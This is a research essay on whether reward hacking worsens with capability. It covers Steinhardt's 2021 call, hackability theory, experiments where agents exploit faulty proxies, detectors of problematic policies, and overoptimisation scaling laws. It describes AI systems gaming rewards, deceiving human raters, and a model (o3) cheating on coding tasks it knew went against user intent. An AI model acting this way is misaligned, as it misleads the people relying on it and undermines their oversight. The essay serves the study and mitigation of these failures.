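# How reward hacking changes as machine-learning systems grow more capable, a question from Steinhardt's 2021 call for research

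## What did Steinhardt's 2021 call ask researchers to measure?

Reward hacking occurs when a machine-learning system scores well on the reward its designers gave it but fails to do what they wanted. For example, an AI player in the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to spin in circles collecting bonus items and ignored the course. The name comes from reinforcement learning, a training method that repeatedly adjusts a system so that its behaviour earns a higher numerical reward. Some researchers call reward hacking specification gaming.

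In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at UC Berkeley, wrote a call for research for the funder Open Philanthropy. In it, he asked whether reward hacking gets worse as systems become more capable, a separate question from whether it happens. He used the term "objective hacking" for reward hacking.

### Proxy and true reward

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use the example of a household robot to explain the problem. The robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its policy, the rule that chooses its actions, is a list of the rooms it cleans, so there are eight possible policies. The owner cares equally about all the rooms, so the true reward, which measures what the owner wants, is one point per clean room. But suppose the owner asks only for a clean attic. The robot then works from a proxy reward, a measurable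 score that stands in for the true one. This proxy gives one point for a clean attic and nothing for the other rooms.

Cleaning the attic alone earns 1 point on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. Cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. Training that increases the proxy reward can therefore lead the robot to clean one room instead of two, even as its proxy score rises.

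For most tasks of interest, nobody can write even a decent proxy by hand. People find it easier to pick the better of two answers, so engineers collect many such comparisons and train a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. The reward model's predictions then serve as the proxy. These predictions will also have errors, which are harder to find than errors in a hand-written proxy because nobody chose them.

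Skalse and colleagues turned the robot's predicament into a definition. Write J₁(π) for the total reward that a policy π earns on average under one reward function, and J₂(π) for the same quantity under another. The two reward functions are *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two reward functions are unhackable if no change of policy that raises one lowers the other. The definition is symmetric, so it does not matter which function is the proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls it canonical and particularly strict. A single pair of policies in the set that violates the condition makes the functions hackable, even if no training run would ever pass through that pair.

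The robot example shows how strict the condition for unhackability is. Suppose the proxy covers the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen. If the robot never acts at random, the proxy and the true reward are an unhackable pair, because any gain on the proxy adds at least one point of true reward and the robot can lose at most one point by not cleaning the kitchen. The pair becomes hackable if the robot can act at random some of the time. A policy that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic nine times in ten, earns 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward. A policy that always cleans only the attic earns 1 on both, so the proxy ranks it higher even though its true reward is lower.

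Skalse and colleagues proved that this holds in general. Over the set of all randomised policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy the same way or if one of them is constant, which makes it useless for training. Over a finite set of policies, any reward function can be paired with a useful one so that the two are unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by adding a condition, roughly that the policies must differ in more than one direction.

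So nearly every realistic proxy is hackable in this sense, and the label is little help in predicting how much harm to expect. Suppose the owner values the attic at 1, the bedroom at 1.5 and the kitchen at 2, while the proxy gives each room one point. The proxy is unhackable with these values, but it becomes hackable if the kitchen's value rises to 3. The attic and bedroom together then score two points on the proxy and the kitchen alone scores one, although the owner values those two rooms at 2.5, half a point less than the kitchen. Experiments are needed to find out whether training would produce the worse policy, and how large the loss would be in a system people care about.

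*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that an experimenter can check more directly. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy that earns less true reward than the base policy.

The term "reward hacking" is also ambiguous. A March 2026 essay, *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, points out that people use it both for training that reinforces undesired behaviour because a faulty reward function favours it, and for cheating by a finished model on a task that someone has described to it. The two often occur together, but one can occur without the other, so a study of one is not necessarily evidence about the other.

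### The call

Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* invited work with deep learning systems (large neural networks) and offered up to $1 million per project over up to two years. Applications were due on January 10, 2022, later extended to January 17. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The request had four directions: measuring and forecasting risks, improving human feedback, interpretability (working out what happens inside a network), and truthful and honest AI.

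Steinhardt wrote *Measuring and forecasting risks*, the document for the measurement direction, with input from the alignment researcher Beth Barnes. It lists objective hacking beside two other risks that might grow with capability. These are "competent misgeneralization", where a system keeps its skills in unfamiliar conditions but uses them for the wrong purpose, and "intent misalignment", where a model understands a request and could answer it well but gives a worse answer. Steinhardt also wanted researchers to watch for new capabilities that appear without warning.

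Steinhardt's main questions about faulty rewards were whether small errors in a reward model can cause large losses of true reward, and whether more capable optimisers amplify or shrink those errors. The definition of hackability answers neither question, because it covers only whether a reversal exists, not how large it is. Steinhardt wanted a way to measure how wrong a reward model is in realistic settings, and then to trace how its errors affect the policy trained on it.

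Steinhardt also asked what it would take to keep rewards good enough, including how much human feedback. He proposed that researchers take a family of increasingly complex tasks and, for each one, add data until the system reliably produced outcomes that people approved of. Plotting the amount of data needed against task complexity would show how fast feedback has to grow.

Steinhardt also asked about the quality of supervision. Rushed crowd workers might approve an answer that a more careful person would reject. Stronger models may need more attentive supervisors, and he wanted to know whether a slightly more attentive supervisor can steer a much more powerful model or whether attentiveness must increase by more than that. Researchers could measure attentiveness by the time or money they give supervisors. Steinhardt considered hacks of human judgment especially worrying because the system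 earns its reward by deceiving people.

Open Philanthropy's 2025 call lists 21 research directions but includes only a narrower form of the question, which is when models exploit the mistakes of human raters. Open Philanthropy invited replications with larger models but ruled out projects that only show that a learned reward model can be hacked.

### What counted as a measurement

Steinhardt defined a measurement as any reproducible quantity, or set of quantities, associated with a phenomenon of interest. Examples include accuracy on a benchmark, a learning curve, the rate at which models disagree, and a few hundred common misconceptions collected to test a model. A single anecdote, a thought experiment, a theorem or a method for improving performance does not qualify. By this standard, neither the CoastRunners boat nor the proofs by Skalse and colleagues count as measurements of reward hacking,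 though the proofs clarify what there is to measure.

The call ranks knowledge of a phenomenon by how much it helps with forecasting:

1. Someone finds an example of it.
2. Researchers investigate it systematically and describe its features.
3. They learn when it tends to increase and when it tends to decrease as they add data, model size or other resources.
4. They describe its scaling behaviour in numbers.

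An example is the least informative kind of result because it shows only that something can happen, not whether it is getting better or worse. Knowing the direction of change is much more useful, but it doesn't show whether the next generation of models will be slightly or much worse. For the most informative kind of result, Steinhardt cited work on scaling laws, equations that relate a quantity such as a language model's error to the model's size and training data. With such a law, a researcher can measure small models and predict a larger one before anybody builds it, as long as the law holds.

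By 2021, researchers had compiled long catalogues of reward hacking cases but had done very little systematic work on the subject. Skalse and colleagues knew of no peer-reviewed paper devoted specifically to it before *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), which varied the capability of agents trained on faulty rewards. Scaling laws for learned reward models followed later in 2022.

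Steinhardt attached conditions that affect how far to trust any such result. Trends found on simple data often fail to hold on richer data, as when a pattern in recognizing handwritten digits disappears with photographs. Measurements also need controls and an estimate of the noise. He added that a careful search for deception would be valuable even if it found none, which matters in a field where striking examples get the attention.

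### Why measure at all

When he announced the call, Steinhardt said that good projects in the area could use $10 million or more. His main argument was that measuring a risk makes it much easier to mobilise resources against it. Few people want to build AI that causes harm, he argued, but it is unclear how large the risks are or what form they will take. Where a developer is indifferent to a harm, measuring it creates political pressure. He also doubted that further conceptual argument would persuade the many machine-learning researchers who thought extreme reward hacking was speculative. He thought concrete examples, and evidence that they become more common as models grow, were far more likely to persuade them.

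One objection is that researchers may be unable to measure the dangerous cases until it is too late. Reward hacking might stay under control while systems are no cleverer than their supervisors, then get out of control once the systems can fool people consistently. Steinhardt replied that researchers can study analogous situations now, for instance by giving a present-day model supervisors who have too little time. He added that measurement can also reveal that a hoped-for trend is unreliable, so it is not the same as extending a trend line.

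This seems right, but it has limits. An experiment with hurried annotators can show whether models exploit a gap in supervision and how the exploitation changes with the size of the gap. It can't show how capable a model must be before even a careful expert's supervision leaves a similar gap. A reassuring result is also weaker evidence than an alarming one, because a system that behaves well in a test may only have lacked the opportunity to misbehave.

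### Two opposed expectations

Steinhardt argued in a later essay, *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization*, that capability should make reward hacking worse, because a stronger optimiser chooses from a richer set of policies and so is more likely to find one that hacks the reward. The formal definition of reward hacking supports this argument, since adding policies to a set can create new pairs that the proxy ranks wrongly but can never remove existing ones. For example, a robot that can only clean the attic or stand still has no way to hack a proxy that counts only the attic, but it gains one if it can also clean the rest of the house.

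The essay also uses a numerical example to show how sudden the change could be. In it, human raters score answers out of 7. A good honest answer gets 6, and a deceptive answer gets 6.5 if it goes unnoticed and 1 if the rater catches it. If deception goes unnoticed with probability p, it scores 6.5p + (1 − p) on average, which exceeds 6 only when p is above about 91%. A model that could deceive raters 90% of the time would therefore score better by staying honest, but at 92% it would score better by deceiving them. Steinhardt expected a smoother curve in practice, because some questions are easier to cheat on than others. Still, with numbers like these, a model could improve for a long time without any visible deception.

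Greater capability might instead make reward hacking rarer, because a stronger model understands the task better and has less need to cheat. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, observes that the older cases could be attributed to a lack of ability. The CoastRunners player had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented, so it could not have known that it was failing to do what its designers wanted. A model that knows what its designers meant and has the skill to do it can earn the reward without cheating. *SpecBench* (2026), a test of coding agents, partly supports this. Its stronger models were better at working out the intent of a specification and relied less on brittle code fitted to the tests they could see, although even the strongest did not close the gap entirely.

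A better understanding of what users want can only prevent the hacks that come from misunderstanding. METR asked o3, an OpenAI model, whether a plan it had just produced for cheating on a programming task adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. It had produced the plan even though it could identify it as contrary to what the user wanted. This is close to intent misalignment, which Steinhardt's call listed separately. On some other tasks, however, o3 reliably judged its hacks to be in line with what users wanted, and METR acknowledges that models may mistake such tests for games in which unconventional solutions are allowed.

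Both expectations could hold at once. A more capable model can carry out more hacks, but it also faces fewer tasks where a hack is the only way to get a high score. Which effect is larger may depend on how hard the tasks are for the model. If so, the same model could look better behaved on an easy benchmark than on a difficult one. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, an essay from 2025, argues that many recent hacks were too difficult for models built before 2024. It predicts that the rate of a difficult hack will jump when models first become able to carry it out, but leaves open how further gains in capability will affect that rate.

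## What happened when larger agents were trained on a wrong reward?

Pan and colleagues tested the expectation that capability makes reward hacking worse. They wrote deliberately faulty proxy rewards for four simulated tasks, trained agents of different sizes on them, and recorded the proxy and true rewards each agent earned. They could calculate the true rewards exactly because they had written those too; the designer of a real system usually can't. They presented an early version at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. In the full paper, from January 2022, they thank Open Philanthropy for supporting Steinhardt.

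### Four tasks and nine faulty rewards

In the traffic task, the agent controls a few autonomous cars among simulated human drivers. One version has a highway on-ramp, and another has a bottleneck where the lanes narrow. In the COVID task, the agent sees test results from a simulated city and can tighten, loosen or keep the social-distancing rules. In the glucose task, it doses insulin for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth task is the Atari game Riverraid, in which the player flies a plane along a river and shoots at enemies.

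The nine proxies contain three kinds of error:

- *Misweighting*: the proxy counts the same things as the true reward but gets their relative importance wrong.
- *Ontological*: the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as average speed in place of commute time.
- *Scope*: the proxy measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time.

Pan and colleagues varied capability by changing the width and depth of the agents' neural networks. The number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a network, ranged over two to four orders of magnitude depending on the task.

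| Task | Error | What is wrong with the proxy | Did true reward fall as networks grew? | Phase transition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Misweighting | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Misweighting | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Ontological | Uses average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Scope | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
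| COVID | Misweighting | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
| COVID | Ontological | Leaves out political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Misweighting | Penalises movement too little | No | No |
| Riverraid | Ontological | Rewards survival without shooting in place of game score | No | No |
| Glucose | Ontological | Uses the patient's health risk in place of the cost of treatment | Yes | No |

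True reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those five, it fell suddenly, at a size where the agent's behavior also changed qualitatively. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition.

Misweighting did harm in one of four cases, ontological errors did harm in three of four, and the only scope error also did harm. Nine cases are too few to rank the kinds of error, but the pattern is plausible because a misweighted proxy gives at least some weight to everything the designer cares about, while a substitute quantity can miss something entirely.

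### What the larger agents did

The on-ramp example shows most clearly how a larger agent can earn more proxy reward by doing something worse. The designers wanted short commutes, but the proxy was average speed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that twenty cars drive along the highway at 25 metres per second while one autonomous car merges at 20. The average speed is (20 × 25 + 20) / 21, or 24.8 metres per second. If the autonomous car stops on the ramp instead, the other cars no longer have to make room, so they reach 28 metres per second and save about four seconds per kilometre. The average rises to (20 × 28 + 0) / 21, or 26.7, even though the autonomous car never arrives.

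With these numbers, stopping gives a higher average than merging only if the highway cars exceed 26 metres per second. It also requires many highway cars. With five instead of twenty, merging gives an average of 24.2 and stopping gives 23.3. In the simulation, the smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, while the larger networks stopped the autonomous cars on the ramp.

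In the COVID task, the larger network tightened restrictions earlier than the smaller one. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so the larger network scored well on a proxy that included only health and the economy. But the true reward also included political cost, and restrictions imposed before clear signs of infection may be unpopular.

The glucose result is less clearly a failure. The proxy measured the patient's health risk, and the true reward measured the cost of treatment for a patient who needed to keep it low. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit would pay for about 4,200 units. Even so, the larger network's treatment cost more overall, though many doctors would prefer it. *Correlated Proxies* later swapped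 the two rewards, treating health as the true reward and cost as the proxy, and its agent let glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range. The two goals conflict, so whether an agent counts as a reward hacker depends on which goal the experimenter treats as the true reward.

Riverraid shows how a wrong reward can be harmless. The proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the ordinary game score. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, so they passed more checkpoints and scored higher despite shooting less. Some agents, however, found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, which let them survive without playing.

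A proxy can produce bad behaviour at every network size, even if the behaviour does not get worse as the network grows. For a later part of the study, one of the researchers labelled policies as acceptable or problematic by comparing their true rewards. Seven of the ten labelled policies for misweighting at the merge were problematic, although an acceleration penalty that is too small is counted as harmless in the size experiment.

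### Other measures of capability

Pan and colleagues also varied training time, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations, each in a single task, because a larger network doesn't always make an agent more capable.

In Riverraid, the true reward favoured staying alive while moving smoothly, and the misweighted proxy penalised jerky movement too little. This proxy was harmless as networks grew, but when the researchers trained an agent on it for longer, true reward rose at first and then fell. The count of five harmful proxies out of nine therefore applies only to network size.

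To test the effect of precision, the researchers rounded the autonomous cars' acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step and then made the step smaller. True reward fell as control became finer, while proxy reward stayed roughly constant. In the COVID task, they increased the rate of random testing, which gave the agent a better picture of infections. Proxy reward again barely changed, and true reward fell slightly.

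These two results support the idea that stronger optimisers do more harm less strongly, because a stronger optimiser should earn more proxy reward and these agents did not. Finer control and better information seem to have changed which of several policies with equally high proxy reward the agents learned.

### Why correlation did not prevent hacking

Pan and colleagues tested whether the agents hacked these proxies only because the proxies had little to do with the true rewards. They ran each of their selected agents 30 times and calculated the correlation between the two rewards, both for agents less than 1% of the way through training and for fully trained ones. Training lowered the correlation, but it usually stayed high. Only average speed at the highway merge had a negative correlation with the true reward.

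Yet in *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan found that the same speed proxy correlates positively with the true reward under a policy that imitates human driving. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp, so in ordinary traffic higher speeds go with shorter commutes. A designer who checked the proxy against ordinary traffic would find nothing wrong with it, but the agent would then create traffic in which the correlation no longer holds.

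Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan built their definition of reward hacking on this observation, and they also derived a remedy from it. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy. Let G be the amount by which a new policy improves the proxy, and T the amount by which it improves the true reward, each in standard deviations under the base policy. If the new policy never does anything that the base policy never does, then

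T ≥ (1/r) × (G − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. It compares how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there, and it grows quickly when the new policy spends time in situations the base policy rarely reaches. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy improves by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward must improve by at least 0.5. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

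The remedy is to penalize this divergence during training by subtracting a term from the proxy reward. Developers of language models already use a similar penalty, but it compares only the probabilities of actions. That isn't enough in the glucose task, where a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step looks close to the base policy, yet over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

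The table gives the median true reward over five training runs for each method, using the best penalty strength the researchers found. All the rewards are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| COVID | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
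| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

Without the penalty, the traffic agent did about 25 times worse than the policy that imitated human driving. With it, agents achieved more than 80% of the improvement available from training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose tasks, but only about 11% in the COVID task. The penalty works by keeping an agent close to familiar behaviour, so it also limits how much a more capable agent can gain by discovering a better strategy.

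Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan chose the penalty strength that gave the most true reward, which nobody can observe during training outside an experiment. Liu and colleagues instead train the agent against the worst true reward that would still have the assumed correlation with the proxy. In the example with χ² equal to 1, this raises the guaranteed improvement in true reward from 0.5 to 0.8. Their agents did better in the worst case, but the method still needs an estimate of the correlation, and they acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it.

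### How sharp were the thresholds?

Phase transitions would make forecasting difficult. If true reward rises with size and then suddenly drops, extrapolating from the smaller agents would predict further improvement just before the failure. Steinhardt had asked for forward-looking measurements. This study shows which way true reward tends to move, but it gives no equation for predicting where a threshold will occur.

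Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, give a geometric reason to expect sudden changes in behaviour. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. In a finite task, the possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and its corners are policies that never act at random. For any proxy reward, at least one of the best policies lies at a corner. In a small example, training kept leading to the same corner as they moved the proxy further from the true reward, until the difference passed a critical value and training led to another corner. In a wider set of experiments on small artificial tasks, they increased the pressure to optimise a proxy, and true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. They did not vary network size, so their account explains how behaviour can switch abruptly but not at what network size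 it would.

The plots by Pan and colleagues are weaker evidence that the switch is sharp. They compare a few model sizes across several orders of magnitude, so a drop between neighbouring points could be spread over a large increase in parameters. The change in behaviour is firmer evidence, since merging and stopping on the ramp are different strategies.

Chance differences between training runs could also produce an apparent threshold. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models that learned addition from different random starting points. At many sizes, the models added longer numbers either well or poorly, with few in between. The researchers could make improvement with size look smooth or sudden by choosing the starting point. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes a similar pattern in language models, where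 the chance of mastering a task increases with size.

If reward hacking behaves the same way, its probability could rise steadily with agent size even though a plot shows a sudden jump. Suppose agents of five increasing sizes have a 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% chance of learning a hack (these numbers are invented). If a researcher trains one agent of each size, there is a 57% chance that every agent below some size behaves well and every agent above it hacks. Training several agents at each size would reveal the gradual rise.

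Results on the traffic task hint at such variation. With one of the weaker penalties in *Correlated Proxies*, the median true reward over five runs was about −1,300, but the standard deviation was 22,600. If one of the five runs had fallen to the level of the unpenalised agent, it would have produced roughly that spread. Thresholds may still be real. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a threshold-like pattern in language models on a coding task, where visible hacking appeared only once models also showed measurable signs of modelling the faulty evaluator.

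### What later studies repeated

Several research groups have reused these tasks, and their results confirm that agents hack the traffic, COVID and glucose proxies, but not that larger agents hack them more. *Correlated Proxies* used one network design per task and tuned the training settings so that hacking would occur when no penalty was applied. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* did not vary network size either. The evidence that hacking increases with agent size in these tasks therefore still comes mainly from the original study.

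The second of these studies does provide evidence about training time. Its method learns a correction to a faulty proxy from comparisons between the agent's behaviour and that of a reference policy. The researchers simulated the people making the comparisons. Agents trained on the corrected rewards outperformed the reference policy in every task. In the traffic and COVID tasks, performance stayed the same or improved with longer training on the corrected reward. In the glucose task, it eventually got worse again, which suggests that the correction had covered only the errors that agents had exploited so far.

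Repeating the experiment would not remove the original result's other limits. Pan and colleagues wrote the proxies by hand to study faulty ones, so five in nine does not estimate how often an ordinary proxy fails. The networks were also small. For comparison, the traffic network in *Correlated Proxies* had four layers of 512 units, or roughly 0.8 million parameters. Like the CoastRunners player, such agents have no general knowledge of the world, so experiments on them can't show whether a better understanding of the designer's purpose would reduce hacking.

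### Trying to detect the change

An agent's true reward may be impossible to observe once it is in use, so Pan and colleagues also created a test for detecting problematic policies, Polynomaly. A detector receives a trusted policy, one that people have checked and found acceptable, and must decide whether an unfamiliar policy is acceptable or problematic. The test contains 74 labelled policies across four traffic problems and one COVID problem. The trusted policies are small or medium-sized networks, because networks of those sizes had earned reasonable true reward without hacking.

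*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives some theoretical support for trusting less capable agents. It proves that, under certain conditions, an agent that is good enough at pursuing a fixed goal about outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour is safe. An intermediate level of capability can produce valuable results. The proof assumes an agent that knows its environment and finds the best policy for its proxy, so it can't be used to tell which real networks are small enough to trust.

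The detectors measure how much the unfamiliar policy's choices differ from the trusted policy's. At each step of a simulation, they calculate the distance between the probabilities that the two policies give to possible actions, using either the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance. The result is either the average distance over all the steps or the range between the largest and smallest distances, and a higher result is a stronger warning.

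Pan and colleagues scored the detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen problematic policy a higher warning score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect detector has 100%. For the misweighted reward in the merge task, there were seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones, which make 21 pairs. A detector that orders 17 of those pairs correctly has an AUROC of 81%.

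All three reported detectors scored below 60% on at least one problem. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence scored 88.9% on the traffic bottleneck but 45.2% on the COVID problem, slightly worse than guessing. The range of the Hellinger distance scored 88.1% on the COVID problem but 57.1% when the traffic proxy measured speed only near the merge. The average Hellinger distance had its lowest score, 55.4%, on the merge problem with average speed as the proxy.

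Small samples make these scores imprecise. With 21 pairs, reversing the order of one changes the AUROC by almost five percentage points. A more basic weakness is that the detectors measure how much a network's choices differ from the trusted policy's, not whether they are harmful. A larger network that drives better than the trusted policy will also make different choices, so a detector may flag it along with one that has learned to block the ramp.

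## How fast does optimising a learned reward model become harmful?

Pan and colleagues wrote their faulty proxies by hand, but developers of language models more often optimise a reward model trained on people's comparisons of answers. At first this tends to improve the answers, but past some point they get worse while the reward model's scores keep rising, which researchers call overoptimisation. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that as researchers optimised a summarising model more heavily, people liked its summaries more and then less, and that the reward model's scores eventually correlated negatively with human preferences.

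### Measuring the amount of optimisation

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers to the same question from a language model and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger n means more optimisation, but unlike reinforcement learning, best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged.

Researchers measure both kinds of change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the starting policy π₀ and the optimised policy π:

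KL = the average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over answers y drawn from π.

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Suppose the starting policy gives a good answer half the time and a bad one otherwise, and the optimised policy always gives the good one. The ratio of the good answer's probability under the optimised policy to its probability under the starting policy is 1/0.5, so the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

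For best-of-n, researchers usually calculate the divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula gives an upper limit, which can be far above the true divergence. In the example with two answers, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, but the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when each possible answer is so improbable that the n draws rarely repeat one, as with long pieces of text.

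### Two laws for the rise and fall

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made overoptimisation predictable. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

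One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, a small proxy selected "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With n = 100, it selected an answer about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. With n = 30,000, it selected a pothole, and the gold score recovered to 0.55. Scores on single questions are erratic like this, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves.

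Write d for the square root of the KL divergence, and R for the gain in average gold score over the starting policy, in standard deviations. The curves are

- for best-of-n, R = d(α − βd);
- for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d).

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy and the method. A higher α means more improvement, and a higher β means the improvement runs out sooner.

The curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1).

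With invented best-of-n coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which corresponds to an n of about 1,400. The gain there is 1.25 standard deviations. It falls to zero at d = 5, but reaching that point would take about 200 billion answers per question. For another reward model with β = 0.4, the peak would be at an n of about 12, and the gain would fall to zero at about 1,400, the best n for the first model.

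Reinforcement learning loses its gain more gradually than best-of-n. Its gain reaches zero at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks, while the gain from best-of-n reaches zero at twice its own peak distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the gain from reinforcement learning peaks at d = 2.7 and reaches zero at d = 7.4.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n law after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted new results up to n = 60,000 well. This is close to the kind of result that Steinhardt's call ranked highest. The reinforcement-learning law also extrapolated well, although it can't be right for very small d, where its slope is infinite. The proxy scores were harder to predict than the gold scores.

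The KL divergence can't be used to compare the two methods, because reinforcement learning needs a much larger divergence for the same improvement. In these experiments, the gold score at a given divergence was the same with or without a penalty on the divergence, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

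### Larger reward models and larger policies

Whether capability makes overoptimisation worse depends on which model is made larger. Larger reward models made it less severe. In the reinforcement-learning experiments, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every size of reward model, while β fell smoothly as size increased, so they could estimate the peak gold score for a reward model from its size.

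Later studies also find that larger reward models help. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) finds that combining several reward models helps further, even when each is about as large as the policy.

Policy size made much less difference. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gave better answers to begin with and gained less from optimisation. The two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, whereas the larger policy's should have peaked at a smaller divergence if stronger optimisers exploit a proxy more. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Gao and colleagues say that a more careful study might find one.

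*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested policies of four sizes, from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, on creative writing. The reward models were language models that read two stories and named the better one, and a 32-billion-parameter judge served as the gold standard. Some of the smaller judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, while others gave only the verdict.

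When a 4-billion-parameter judge gave its reasoning, larger policies started to decline sooner. The two smallest policies were still near their best when training ended at about step 460. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320. The 8-billion-parameter policy reached the highest peak of the four, but did so around step 130. When a judge of the same size gave only verdicts, larger policies achieved higher gold ratings and did not show this early decline.

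The results with the reasoning judge fit the idea that a more capable policy finds a judge's weaknesses sooner, though Raychev and colleagues did not establish that this was the cause. These results also don't directly contradict the earlier result from Gao and colleagues, who compared policies at the same KL divergence. The peaks here are timed by training step, and a larger policy may have changed more by a given step.

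Increasing the size of the judge usually helped, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the best verdict-only judge was the largest, at 14 billion parameters, but among the judges that reasoned, one with 8 billion parameters did slightly better than one with 14 billion.

### Why the true reward falls

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues used a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant to distinguish several reasons this happens.

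*Regressional* Goodhart effects come from noise in the proxy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Taller players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best one. Suppose the proxy is the sum of the true reward and independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance. An answer with a proxy score of 2 then has an expected true reward of 1. Choosing answers with higher proxy scores still increases the expected true reward, but only by half as much as the proxy score increases.

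Noise of this kind can't explain why the gold score eventually falls, but noise with more frequent extreme errors could. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the errors have a heavy enough tail, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest proxy scores. Most of the top answers then score highly because of a large error.

*Extremal* effects occur when optimisation leads to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after extra words stop helping. Gao and colleagues think these effects are the main cause of the fall, and so of the β term. If they are right, larger reward models have a lower β because they score unfamiliar answers more accurately.

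A proxy can also rely on a feature that accompanies quality without causing it. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative. Manheim and Garrabrant call this *causal* Goodhart, and in these experiments it would look much like noise.

*Adversarial* effects occur when a policy manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to do this and warned that the laws may fail once models can. They suggested that manipulation might cause phase changes that break the smooth trends, which would resemble the phase transitions Pan and colleagues reported. Steinhardt's example of the deceived raters describes the same danger. Even if the laws are accurate for the models of 2022, they may not predict such a change.

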